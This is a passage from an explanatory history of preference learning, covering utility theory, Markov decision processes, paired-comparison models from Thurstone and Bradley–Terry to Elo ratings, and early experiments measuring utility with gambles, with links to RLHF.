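# The history of preference learning, from utility elicitation to reinforcement learning from human feedback

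## What it means to learn a preference

Preference learning is the attempt to infer what people want from what they choose, say or do, and to express it in numbers that can guide a decision or train a machine. Psychologists began this work in the 1920s by asking people to compare things two at a time. Economists, decision analysts and market researchers developed their own methods from the 1940s on, mostly to advise people facing hard choices or to predict what customers would buy. Since the late 2010s, AI companies have used the same kind of data, records of which of two options a person thinks is better, to train the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

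### Preference and utility

A preference is one person's ranking of one option over another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes it as a subjective comparative evaluation. "Ana likes tea" doesn't report a preference because it doesn't compare tea with anything. If Ana prefers tea to coffee, she may say so, show it by choosing tea, or leave an observer to infer it from her behavior. What she says, what she chooses and what the observer infers may differ.

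A utility function gives each option a number, with higher numbers for preferred options. Economists once treated utility as basic. They thought it was an amount of pleasure and that people preferred whatever gave them more of it. In the 1900s, Vilfredo Pareto argued that nobody had an accurate way to measure pleasure, so economists should study only which option a person ranks higher. Preference became the basic concept, with utility as a convenient way to write preferences down.

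Utility in Pareto's sense is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. If Ana prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, then 3, 2 and 1 describe her preferences, and so do 300, 2 and 1. In a cardinal utility function, the sizes of the gaps also matter, so they show whether Ana gains more by moving from milk to coffee or from coffee to tea. Many practical decisions require such comparisons. A patient considering a treatment with a 10% risk of a serious side effect has to know how bad the side effect is relative to the benefit, and a ranking of outcomes does not contain that information.

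### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive cardinal utilities from rankings alone, by having people rank lotteries as well as sure things. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had worked out a similar method in 1926.

Offer Ana a choice between a cup of coffee and a covered cup that holds tea with probability p and milk otherwise. When p is close to 1 she takes the covered cup, and when p is close to 0 she takes the coffee. Somewhere in between she does not care which she gets. Say this happens at p = 0.7. Now set the utility of tea at 1 and of milk at 0. The utility of coffee has to equal the expected utility of the gamble that Ana finds exactly as good:

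u(coffee) = 0.7 × u(tea) + 0.3 × u(milk) = 0.7

So the step from milk to coffee is worth 0.7 and the step from coffee to tea 0.3. Decision analysts later made this question, known as the standard gamble, a routine tool.

One question always yields a number. The theorem gives the conditions under which the numbers from all possible questions fit together. Textbooks usually state four axioms:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
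- **Transitivity.** Someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. No outcome is so wonderful or so terrible that the slightest chance of it outweighs everything else.
- **Independence.** If A is better than B, then a 40% chance of A with a 60% chance of C is better than a 40% chance of B with a 60% chance of C. The same holds for any other C and any other odds above zero.

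Anyone whose preferences satisfy all four axioms prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability.

The utility function is unique except for its zero and its unit. Multiplying Ana's numbers by 100 and adding 10 gives 10 for milk, 80 for coffee and 110 for tea. Every choice between lotteries stays the same, and coffee is still seven tenths of the way from milk to tea. Stretching some gaps by a larger factor than others would produce numbers that no longer match Ana's answers about gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern compared this with the history of temperature. At first people could only tell that one body felt warmer than another, but thermometers later fixed everything except the zero and the size of a degree.

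The result concerns only one person's utility. Ben's zero and unit are as arbitrary as Ana's, so adding their utilities takes a further assumption about how to compare them. The result also doesn't account for someone who enjoys gambling for its own sake. Von Neumann and Morgenstern conceded that they had practically defined utility as whatever quantity makes expected values the right thing to calculate.

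Even the axioms that look harmless are open to doubt. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wondered whether people can always rank two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda. One argument against transitivity uses a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. A drinker is indifferent between neighboring cups because nobody can taste the difference, yet clearly prefers one end of the row to the other.

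The usual defense of transitivity is the money pump argument. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay ten cents for each swap and keep trading in a cycle until the money runs out. This is a reason to avoid cyclic preferences, but it is not evidence that people avoid them.

### Acting over time

Ana's utilities belong to single outcomes. A robot or a program usually takes many actions in a row, and each one changes what it can do next. The standard description of this problem is the Markov decision process, which Richard Bellman introduced under that name in 1957. Sutton and Barto (2018) define it in *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. At each step, the agent is in a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a number called the *reward*, and moves to a new state. The probabilities of the next state and reward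 depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

Suppose a delivery robot has three states: at the depot, on the ramp, or at the customer's door, where the run ends. From the depot, it can try the stairs, which are quick but slippery, or take the ramp.

| State | Action | Next state | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
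| Depot | Stairs | Door | 0.5 | 10 |
| Depot | Stairs | Depot (it slips back) | 0.5 | −2 |
| Depot | Ramp | Ramp | 1 | 0 |
| Ramp | Continue | Door | 1 | 10 |

A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in each state. "Always take the stairs" is a policy for this robot. The *return* is the total reward from some point onward, usually with *discounting*, which multiplies a reward one step later by a fraction γ, a reward two steps later by γ², and so on. Reinforcement learning searches by trial and error for a policy with the highest expected return.

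With γ = 0.9 the ramp gives 0 now and 10 one step later, for a return of 9. For the stairs, let V be the expected return of always trying them. Half the time the robot gets 10 and is done. The other half it loses 2 and faces the same problem again, one step later:

V = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−2 + 0.9 × V)

This gives V ≈ 7.3, so the ramp is better. Equations like this one, which relate the value of a state to the values of the states that can follow it, are called Bellman equations, and most of reinforcement learning consists of ways to solve them approximately. If the designer cares more about delay and lowers γ to 0.5, the stairs become better in the same building, with a value of about 5.3 compared with 5 for the ramp.

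The return of a whole run works much like a utility, but the reward at a single step does not. Adding a constant to every utility changes no decision, while adding one to every reward can. If γ stays at 0.5 and every reward in the table rises by 3, the ramp now beats the stairs by 9.5 to 9.3. The increase adds 4.5 to the ramp, which always takes two steps, but only 4 to the stairs, where half the runs end after one step and the later bonuses in long runs are heavily discounted. In a task that never ends, the constant would make no difference.

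Sutton and Barto hypothesize that all goals and purposes amount to maximizing the expected sum of a reward signal. They also warn that the signal has to capture what the designer wants. A chess program rewarded for taking pieces may learn to take them and still lose the game. Rewarding only wins fixes this in chess, but nobody knows how to write down a reward for a polite conversation or a good summary, so researchers try to learn it from people instead.

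### Where the numbers come from

Suppose the robot's owner cannot supply the 10 and the −2. The owner knows that late parcels annoy customers and that falls damage the robot, but not how to weigh one against the other. An engineer who wants to find the relative weights can use three kinds of evidence.

One way to learn a preference is to ask the owner about gambles or trade-offs, such as whether they would accept a one in five risk of a fall to save ten minutes. If the owner's preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the answers lead almost directly to cardinal utilities. This is also the hardest method for the owner, who has to think clearly about probabilities and about outcomes they may never have encountered.

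Learning from observed behavior requires no extra work from the people observed. The engineer can watch an experienced courier take the ramp every day and look for a reward function that makes this sensible, which computer scientists call inverse reinforcement learning. But too many reward functions fit. With γ at 0.9, the ramp is the right choice whether the penalty for a slip is 2, 5 or 500. The courier may also be taking the ramp only because of a bad knee. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference as choice, which would eliminate the gap between them by definition, but most economists did not adopt his proposal. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) cites the economist Amartya Sen's 1973 objection that choosing something and preferring it are different.

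Or the engineer can show the owner two recorded deliveries and ask which went better. People find such comparisons easy, often much easier than doing the task or scoring it. Each answer carries very little information, though, and is only ordinal. To work out how much better one delivery is than another, one has to use the inconsistency in people's answers. If the owner picks delivery A over B 95% of the time, and B over C only 55% of the time, then A is presumably much better than B, and B only slightly better than C. The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models turn this idea into formulas.

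Such a model is usually fitted by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameter values under which the observed data would have been most probable. Suppose the owner prefers the ramp delivery in 7 of 10 comparisons. If the true chance of preferring it is p, a particular sequence with 7 such answers has probability p⁷(1 − p)³. This is about 0.0010 at p = 0.5, 0.0022 at p = 0.7 and 0.0017 at p = 0.8, and it is highest at exactly p = 0.7. In the Bradley–Terry model, that estimate puts the ramp's score about 0.85 above that of the stairs. *The Epic Story of Maximum Likelihood* (Stigler, 2008) shows that the mathematics behind this seemingly simple principle was difficult, and follows the work from well before Ronald Fisher, the statistician most closely associated with the method, to Lucien Le Cam's dissertation.

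Gambles and comparisons can both be used to build cardinal scales, but the scales measure different things. Distances on Ana's utility scale reflect which risks she would take, while distances on a scale built from comparisons reflect how reliably people tell the options apart. Neither theory implies that the two scales should match. Anyone who fits scores to comparisons and then trains a machine to maximize the average score assumes that they do, at least roughly.

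### Costs, rewards and preferences

Economists use the term utility, psychologists scale value, control engineers cost and computer scientists reward. Lambert and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to treat these as the same quantity, with the sign reversed for cost. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model against scores learned from human judgments, has inherited this mistake.

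The term cost comes from control theory, where costs are typically physical and measurable, such as the energy a machine uses, and an engineer can often say what the best achievable value is. The word reward comes from research on animal learning, including Edward Thorndike's law of effect and B. F. Skinner's work on conditioning, and the term reinforcement learning reached engineering in the 1960s. In a Markov decision process, the reward is a fixed function, so the same state and action always give the same expected reward. Preferences, by contrast, drift over time and depend on details as slight as how a screen displays the options. A worker who judges hundreds of pairs of texts in a row may apply a different standard by the end, yet the usual fitting procedure treats every judgment as independent.

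In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF, Lambert points out that "value" means an estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral principle in discussions of AI alignment. Lambert adds that papers on RLHF use both senses without always separating them.

In *Lecture 8* of a course based on the same book, Lambert argues that essentially none of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions are met in RLHF, since preferences there shift, depend on framing, can be circular and have many dimensions. This seems right as a description of the people doing the labeling. A model of noisy comparisons can still predict the next judgment quite well when nobody satisfies the axioms, but the theorem then no longer justifies treating the fitted score as somebody's utility and maximizing it. The score also usually combines the judgments of many people, while the theorem covers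 only one person's preferences. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining individual rankings into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

### The periods in brief

The dates overlap because the fields worked side by side, often without reading one another.

- **1927 to 1978:** Psychologists and statisticians turn paired comparisons into numerical scales. Thurstone's model dates from 1927, Bradley and Terry's paper from 1952.
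- **1948 to 1990:** Economists and decision analysts measure utility by asking people about gambles.
- **1964 to 2005:** Market researchers work out how much each feature of a product adds to its appeal.
- **1964 to 2010:** Control theorists, and later computer scientists, infer the objective behind observed behavior. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell publish algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning in 2000.
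- **1991 to 2010:** AI researchers write programs that decide which question to ask a person next.
- **2001 to 2017:** Reinforcement learning researchers begin to replace numerical rewards with comparisons of behaviors.
- **2017 to 2019:** Paul Christiano and colleagues train deep neural networks on human comparisons, and others extend the method.
- **2016 to 2021:** Researchers learn rewards for text, with summarization as an early test.
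- **2022 to 2026:** Companies train general assistants this way, then add written criteria to the judgments of human labelers.

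## Scaling values from paired comparisons, 1927 to 1978

Early experimental psychologists often asked people which of two weights felt heavier. They knew the true weights and wanted to find out how small a difference people could detect. In 1927 Louis Thurstone, a psychologist at the University of Chicago, used comparisons to measure qualities that have no physical scale, such as the seriousness of a crime or the quality of a piece of handwriting. He used the inconsistency in people's comparisons to work out how far apart two items were.

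### The law of comparative judgment

Thurstone's *A Law of Comparative Judgment* starts with a single observer who repeatedly compares the same things, such as handwriting samples. Each time the observer looks at a sample, it produces a reaction, which Thurstone called the *discriminal process*. He declined to say whether this process was psychical, neural, chemical or electrical. It varies from one occasion to the next. Its most common value is the sample's position on the scale, S, and its standard deviation, σ, is the sample's *discriminal dispersion*. An ambiguous sample, which looks excellent one day and mediocre the next, has a large dispersion.

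When the observer compares two samples, the one that produces the higher reaction at that moment wins. The gap between the two reactions follows a normal curve with mean S₁ − S₂ and variance σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂, where r is the correlation between the two reactions. Let x₁₂ be the share of comparisons that sample 1 wins, converted into standard deviations on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. Then

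S₁ − S₂ = x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂)

The problem can't be solved as it stands, because each new pair adds another unknown r. Thurstone set out five cases that make it progressively easier. From Case III on, each case keeps the assumptions of the one before it.

| Case | Assumption | S₁ − S₂ equals |
|---|---|---|
| I | One observer judges every pair many times, and r is the same for all pairs | x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2rσ₁σ₂) |
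| II | Many observers judge each pair once, and their reactions to an item form a normal curve | the same |
| III | r is zero | x₁₂ √(σ₁² + σ₂²) |
| IV | The dispersions differ only slightly | about 0.707 x₁₂ (σ₁ + σ₂) |
| V | All dispersions have the same value, σ | 1.414 x₁₂ σ |

Case I needs at least five samples. One sample sets the zero and the unit of the scale, which leaves nine unknowns (four scale values, four dispersions and r), and the ten possible pairs give ten equations.

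In Case V, a table of the normal curve is enough to convert percentages into relative distances. The robot owner's 95% for delivery A over B and 55% for B over C become x values of 1.64 and 0.13, so A is about thirteen times as far from B as B is from C. The psychologist Edward Thorndike had already scaled handwriting the same way without giving the theory behind it. Thurstone thought Case V was suitable for rough work and warned against assuming equal dispersions without a test.

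Setting r to zero is also a guess. It is positive if a judge in a generous mood sees more merit in both samples, and negative if a very fine sample makes the one next to it look worse. Thurstone expected both effects to be small for things as complicated as handwriting.

Thurstone treated the normal curve as a matter of definition rather than an assumption, at least for a single observer. The scale is an invention, so he adjusted its spacing until the observer's reactions to a sample formed a normal curve. This is always possible for one sample, but whether the same spacing also works for neighboring samples is an empirical question. Thurstone wrote that an experiment to settle it might be the most fundamental discovery yet in psychological measurement. Without such an experiment, he relied on how well the resulting scales fitted the data.

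### Nineteen offenses

Thurstone's *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, also from 1927, applied the method to moral opinion. At the University of Chicago, 266 students compared 19 offenses, from vagrancy to homicide, in all 171 possible pairs. They underlined the more serious offense in each pair and had to guess if unsure. Each student got a sheet of definitions, because some students in earlier trials had not known all the terms.

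Thurstone converted each of the 171 proportions into a value of x. If all the errors are equal, an offense's position on the scale is simply its average x over all its comparisons. Vagrancy came last and became the zero point. Thurstone then dropped the assumption of equal errors, estimated a separate one for each offense, and calculated what the proportions should have been. For seduction (scale value 2.273, error 0.438) and forgery (1.562, error 0.613) the calculation runs:

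- Distance: 2.273 − 1.562 = 0.711
- Standard deviation of the difference: √(0.438² + 0.613²) = 0.753
- x = 0.711 / 0.753 = 0.94, which corresponds to 83%

In fact, 82% of the students called seduction worse. With equal errors the calculation would have given 76%, so the separate errors matter here. Some other results were off by 6 or 7 percentage points, and a few by 8 or 9.

Thurstone had fitted the scale to the same answers, so this did not test whether it could predict new ones. Still, fewer than forty numbers reproduced 171 proportions fairly well, which is decent evidence that opinions about crime are orderly enough to scale. The students' ranking reflected the morals of their time, with all four sex offenses on the list ranked as more serious than every property offense.

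Rape ranked above homicide at the top of the scale, although 56% of students called homicide worse when they compared the two directly. This can happen because the direct comparison is only one of the 18 that go into each average, and lopsided pairs count heavily. If 97% of students called homicide worse than vagrancy and 99% called rape worse than vagrancy, that difference of about five students would raise rape relative to homicide by more than the 56% majority lowers it. In his paper on the law, Thurstone recommended giving extreme proportions less weight because they are less reliable, but the offenses study used an unweighted sum.

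Thurstone suggested that the reversal might be due to chance, which is plausible because 56% of 266 students is only about two standard errors from an even split. But such a reversal could also occur in a larger sample. Each offense gets a single score based on all 18 of its comparisons, so the scores of two offenses can contradict the majority vote between them.

Thurstone worried more that the theory describes one observer who judges the same pair hundreds of times, whereas the study had 266 observers who judged each pair once. Thurstone called this "a weak point in the argument". Perhaps every student wavers and would call seduction worse than forgery 82 times out of 100, or perhaps 82% of students are certain that it is worse and the other 18% are certain that it isn't. Both groups would produce the same table, but in the second the distance on the scale only records how the group divides.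 Thurstone defended the method by pointing out that the calculated proportions matched the observed ones. Either group could produce a good match, however, and in the paper on the law Thurstone had called the substitution of a group for one observer safe only if the group was not "split in some curious way".

Even the unit of the scale may depend on the question. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described a master's thesis in which five groups of people compared the same nationalities. One group said which they would rather associate with, another which they would rather have as a fellow student, and another which they would rather have their sister marry. The order of the nationalities hardly changed, but the proportions looked quite different. Thurstone thought the wording had probably changed the dispersions. If so, distances measured with one question would not apply to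 another, because the dispersions supply the unit. Thurstone also wrote that economists faced the same problem in measuring utility.

### Zermelo's chess players

In 1928 the German mathematician Ernst Zermelo, better known for work on set theory, arrived at a very similar model from chess. If everyone in a tournament plays everyone else equally often, adding up the points gives a fair ranking. Zermelo wanted a method for tournaments where they do not. Glickman, in *Introductory note to 1928*, describes the solution. Each player i has an unknown positive strength uᵢ, and

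P(i beats j) = uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ)

If two players have strengths uᵢ and uⱼ, the first beats the second with probability uᵢ / (uᵢ + uⱼ), so a player three times as strong as an opponent wins three games out of four on average. With v = ln u, this probability becomes 1 / (1 + e^−(vᵢ − vⱼ)), the logistic function of the difference between the two players' scores, vᵢ and vⱼ. This is now usually called the Bradley–Terry model.

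Zermelo estimated the strengths by maximum likelihood, at a time when that method was still new. The best strengths have no direct formula, so Zermelo found them by repeating a calculation. If player i has won wᵢ games and has played nᵢⱼ games against each opponent j, the next estimate is

new uᵢ = wᵢ / Σⱼ [nᵢⱼ / (uᵢ + uⱼ)]

This amounts to multiplying a player's current strength by the ratio of their actual wins to the wins predicted from the current strengths. Players who won more than predicted move up and those who won less move down, until the predicted and actual totals agree for everyone.

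Bradley (1982), in *Paired Comparisons*, runs the calculation on a taste test of four versions of a product. Each version's strength starts at 0.25. Version 1 took part in 251 comparisons and won 66. With equal strengths it should have won 125.5, so its strength falls by nearly half. After each round, Bradley rescales the strengths to add up to 1.

| Version | Comparisons | Wins | Start | After one round | Final |
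|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 251 | 66 | 0.25 | 0.137 | 0.108 |
| 2 | 261 | 205 | 0.25 | 0.409 | 0.519 |
| 3 | 117 | 56 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.229 |
| 4 | 115 | 45 | 0.25 | 0.204 | 0.143 |

The final strengths imply that version 2 should win about 116 of its 140 comparisons with version 1, and it won 112. No taster compared versions 3 and 4, but the model still gives version 3 a 62% chance of beating version 4, because tasters had compared each of them with versions 1 and 2.

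The method fails for a player who has won every game, since no finite strength is high enough. Zermelo showed that for the method to work, however the players are divided into two groups, somebody in each group must have beaten somebody in the other. The procedure is also slow. Newman (2022), in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, rearranged the same equation into a different repeated calculation that reaches the same answer, in some cases more than a hundred times faster.

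Zermelo tried the method on the 1924 New York chess tournament. The winner, Emanuel Lasker, a mathematician and former world champion, wrote to Zermelo in 1929 to express his appreciation, but few others noticed the work.

### Bradley, Terry and the taste testers

Work on paired comparisons mostly stopped for about 25 years. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published Zermelo's model again. They did not cite Zermelo, and Glickman suspects they did not know of his paper. In 1957 Lester Ford derived some of the same results, apparently unaware of either earlier version.

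Bradley and Terry wanted to help people who test food. Bradley (1953), in *Some Statistical Methods in Taste Testing and Quality Evaluation*, described the problems with asking tasters for scores. Some tasters use the whole range and others only part of it, and tasting many samples dulls the palate. Bradley quoted two food researchers who called a numerical scale a "rubber yardstick". They had repeatedly seen a wide gap between the average scores of two samples shrink once tasters also tried a third, better one. Tasters who only have to say which of two samples is better don't need a scale or have to remember samples for long.

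Zermelo had wanted a ranking, but food researchers also needed to know whether the items differed at all. Bradley and Terry supplied tests for this, along with tables that spared researchers the repeated calculation. In one of their examples, two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three different diets, each comparing every pair of diets five times.

| Diet | Wins, judge 1 | Wins, judge 2 | Wins, pooled | Strength, judge 1 | Strength, judge 2 | Strength, pooled |
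|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 | 12 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

Judge 1 disliked the first diet and judge 2 liked it best, so the diets look much alike in the pooled data. The test statistic for a difference between them is 1.07, whereas chance alone would give 2 on average. With separate strengths for each judge, it rises to 9.58, whereas chance would give 4. A researcher who pooled the judges would have concluded that diet made no difference, because nearly all of the effect lay in their disagreement. So few tastings prove little about pork, but they show how much Thurstone's weak point can matter.

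The new model was also very close to Thurstone's. Replacing the normal curve in Thurstone's theory with another bell-shaped curve, the logistic density, gives the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, with ln u in place of Thurstone's S. In the 1953 paper, Bradley thanked the statistician Ronald Fisher for a suggestion about this link between the models. The two curves are hard to tell apart in practice. In a later review, Bradley mentioned a comparison of the two models on tests of typewriter carbon paper, where they gave similar results.

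### Luce's axiom and a different kind of noise

So far the formula had rested mainly on convenience. Zermelo had simply asserted it, and Bradley and Terry had extended it by analogy from the case of two options. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce derived it from a principle about choice. Suppose a diner picks soup, pasta or fish with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the kitchen runs out of fish. Under Luce's choice axiom the odds between soup and pasta stay at 5 to 3, so the diner now picks soup with probability 0.625 and pasta with probability 0.375. In general, if T is the full menu and S a shorter one, then

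P_S(i) = P_T(i) / Σₖ P_T(k), with the sum taken over the options k in S.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the model follows directly from Luce's choice axiom. Let πᵢ, the strength of option i, be the probability that the person picks i from the full menu. When the menu contains only i and j, the axiom implies that the person picks i with probability πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ), which is the Bradley–Terry model.

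Luce argued that people often narrow down their options in stages. He thought the stages should not affect the final probabilities in a simple decision, but expected that they would in a complicated one. Luce's axiom also gives implausible predictions for near-duplicates. If a restaurant that serves soup and pasta adds a second pasta dish that differs only in shape, the new dish will probably take most of its orders from the first pasta, but the axiom implies that soup loses the same fraction of its orders as the first pasta does.

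Thurstone's picture, in which a noisy reaction decides each comparison, leads to the same formula if the noise has the right shape. Let the reaction to option i be a score λᵢ plus random noise from a Gumbel distribution, also called the double exponential. This is a lopsided curve that statisticians use for extreme values, such as the highest flood of each year. The chance that the noise falls below x is exp(−e^−x). With πᵢ = e^λᵢ, the chance that the whole reaction to option i falls below x is

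Fᵢ(x) = exp(−πᵢ e^−x)

Option i wins if its reaction takes some value x and the reaction to j falls below x. To get the probability of a win, multiply the density of the first, Fᵢ′(x), by the chance of the second, Fⱼ(x), and add up over all x:

P(i beats j) = ∫ Fⱼ(x) Fᵢ′(x) dx = ∫ πᵢ e^−x exp(−(πᵢ + πⱼ) e^−x) dx = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

The last step works because the integral would equal exactly 1 if πᵢ + πⱼ stood at the front in place of πᵢ.

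In 1967, W. A. Thompson and J. Singh proposed a reason why people's reactions might have this shape. They supposed that a sensation results from many small stimuli. If the brain averages them, the sensation follows a normal curve, which gives Thurstone's model. If only the strongest one counts, it usually follows a Gumbel curve, which gives Bradley–Terry. Paired comparisons cannot confirm this explanation, because other kinds of noise give the same probabilities for pairs, as Yellott (1977) proves in *The Relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. Yellott credits the link between Gumbel noise and Luce's axiom to Eric Holman and A. A. J. Marley. The link proved more useful for choices among many options, where the economist Daniel McFadden used it to build models of consumer demand.

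### Elo ratings

A chess federation has thousands of members whose strength changes from year to year. Around 1960 it could not refit a model to all their games after every tournament. Arpad Elo, a physics professor in Milwaukee and a strong player, devised a rule that needs only the two players' ratings and the latest result:

new rating = old rating + K × (S − E)

S is 1 for a win, ½ for a draw and 0 for a loss. E is the score to expect from the ratings, and K sets how far a single game can move them. In the version now in general use, a player who leads by D points has

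E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Suppose Ana has a rating of 1800, Ben has a rating of 1600 and K is 32. Ana's expected score is 1 / (1 + 10^−0.5) = 0.76. If she wins, she gains 32 × 0.24 = 7.7 points and Ben loses 7.7. If she loses, she loses 32 × 0.76 = 24.3 points and Ben gains 24.3. If Ana wins 76% of the time, her average gain is 0.76 × 7.7 − 0.24 × 24.3, which is zero apart from rounding, so her rating tends to stay where it is.

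This rule is also a way of fitting the Bradley–Terry model. Let p = 1 / (1 + e^−(λ_A − λ_B)) be the model's probability that Ana beats Ben. The log-likelihood of a single game is ln p if she wins and ln(1 − p) if she loses. To see how to improve the fit, differentiate with respect to λ_A. The slope is 1 − p after a win and −p after a loss, which in both cases equals S − p. For λ_B the slope has the opposite sign. Gradient ascent, a standard way of maximizing a function, moves each parameter a small step in proportion to its slope:

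new λ_A = λ_A + step × (S − p)

An Elo rating is λ multiplied by 400 / ln 10 (about 174), plus a constant. On that scale, p becomes E, the step becomes K, and the two rules are identical. So an Elo update is one gradient step on the likelihood of the most recent game, with a draw counted as half a win and half a loss.

The two methods still give somewhat different answers. Zermelo's procedure weighs all the games equally and stops at the best fit. Elo's rule uses each game once, in order, and its ratings never converge because K stays the same. Under Elo's rule, old results gradually lose their influence, which helps when players improve or decline.

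Elo started from the normal curve, as Thurstone had, and the chess federations later moved to the logistic formula. The match with gradient ascent is exact only for the logistic version. With a lead of 200 points, the higher-rated player's expected score is 76% under both curves. At 400 points the normal curve gives 92% and the logistic 91%, and at 600 points they give 98% and 97%.

The US Chess Federation introduced Elo's rating system in 1960, and FIDE, the world chess federation, adopted it in 1970, according to FIDE's *Anniversary of Arpad Elo*. Bobby Fischer led FIDE's first list in 1971 with 2760 points. Elo set out the theory in a 1978 book that did not cite Zermelo. Public leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes now use the same mathematics.

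### What one score per item assumes

All these models give each item a single score, and the scores of two items determine the odds between them, which is a strong restriction. In the Bradley–Terry model the odds multiply, so if A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, A must beat C at 6 to 1, or 86% of the time. Thurstone's Case V gives 87% for the same two odds. Hamilton and colleagues credit the statistician I. J. Good with proving in 1955 that this multiplication rule leads to the Bradley–Terry model.

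The rule can fail when items differ in more than one respect and people attend to different respects in different pairs. Bradley, who had fitted the model to a lot of food and consumer data, reported that it usually fitted well. When it did not, one item often had a characteristic that the others lacked. Tasters may have judged by that characteristic in pairs that included the item, and by something else in other pairs.

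A single score per item also cannot represent a lasting cycle, in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A. The models do allow occasional cycles, since a judge who tossed a coin for each of three pairs would produce one a quarter of the time. But suppose that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in 80% of comparisons, and that each pair is compared equally often. The Bradley–Terry estimates depend only on how many times each pair was compared and how many times each item won in total. All three items have the same number of wins, so their scores come out equal and the model predicts 50% for every pair. Reversing all the results would not change the scores. Anyone who looked only at the scores would conclude that people were indifferent, when they have clear but cyclic preferences. Around 1940 the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith had proposed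 counting the cycles in each judge's answers, a check that needs no scale.

The assumption that all judgments are independent is also doubtful when each person makes many of them. Thurstone's 266 students gave about 45,000 answers. A student with strict views on sex offenses could apply them in 66 of the 171 pairs, so those 66 answers carry much less information than 66 answers from different people. Formulas that treat every answer as independent make the scores look more precise than they are.

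## Measuring utility by asking about gambles, 1948 to 1990

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone who satisfies their axioms has a cardinal utility function, but they did not measure anyone's. Frederick Mosteller, a Harvard statistician who had moved into experimental psychology, decided around the start of 1948 to try to measure real people's utility functions. He worked out the design in letters to the economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage, and ran the experiment in spring 1949 with Philip Nogee, a psychology graduate student.

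### Poker dice at Harvard

Moscati describes the procedure in *Measuring the Economizing Mind in the 1940s and 1950s*. Ten Harvard undergraduates and five Massachusetts National Guardsmen each got a dollar to gamble with at the start of every session. The experimenters showed a poker hand and named a prize, and the players knew the odds of beating the hand. A player who accepted the bet rolled five dice, won the prize if the roll beat the hand, and otherwise lost 5¢. A player who refused kept his money.

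Set the utility of no change at 0 and of losing 5¢ at −1. If a player has probability p of winning and does not care whether he takes the bet, the prize M must satisfy

p × u(M) − (1 − p) = 0, so u(M) = (1 − p) / p

For a hand that the dice beat one time in six, this gives u(M) = 5. The experimenters then looked for the prize that left a player indifferent, which had a utility of 5 for him. Seven hands of different strengths gave seven points on each player's curve, with utilities from 0.5 to 101. Mosteller and Nogee varied the prize because most people understand money better than probabilities. In theory, they could have fixed the prize and varied the odds to the same effect.

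Players never said they were indifferent, and they sometimes refused a bet they had accepted before. Mosteller and Nogee dealt with both problems by borrowing from Thurstone. They offered the same bets many times and defined the indifference point as the prize at which a player accepted the bet half the time.

Mosteller and Nogee obtained curves for everyone except one student, whose choices were too erratic. The students were mostly averse to risk, and the Guardsmen mostly liked it. Mosteller and Nogee then used the curves to predict choices about more complicated bets with two hands. They admitted that the predictions were not as good as they had hoped, though the general direction was right.

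### Nonsense syllables at Stanford

The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the psychologist Sidney Siegel thought they could improve on the Harvard design. In *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility* (1955), they raised three objections to it. One was that players nearly always chose between gambling and not gambling, so anyone who enjoyed gambling for its own sake would distort the scale. Another was that the calculation assumed a player told he had a one in six chance would act as if he did.

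Their main objection was that Mosteller and Nogee had assigned numbers without properly testing whether the numbers formed a scale. If the method gives outcomes A, B, C and D the utilities 0, 1, 2 and 3, the person should be indifferent between an even chance of A or D and an even chance of B or C, because the utilities in each pair add up to 3. The equal spacing of the numbers is only an assumption until somebody checks predictions like this one.

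The Stanford experiment, in the first half of 1954, used nineteen male students who had signed up through the university's employment office for dull work at a dollar an hour. When they arrived to do stapling, the experimenters offered to let them gamble with their two dollars of wages instead. Only one person declined. The experimenters had promised the employment office, without telling the subjects, that nobody would average less than two dollars a session.

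The whole design depended on an event that each subject considered exactly as likely as not. Coins did not work, because most people in the pilot studies preferred either heads or tails. The experimenters finally had a die made with the meaningless syllable ZOJ on three faces and ZEJ on the other three, and nobody favored either. With such a die the probabilities cancel. If a subject is indifferent between a gamble on x or y and a gamble on z or w, then

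u(x) + u(y) = u(z) + u(w)

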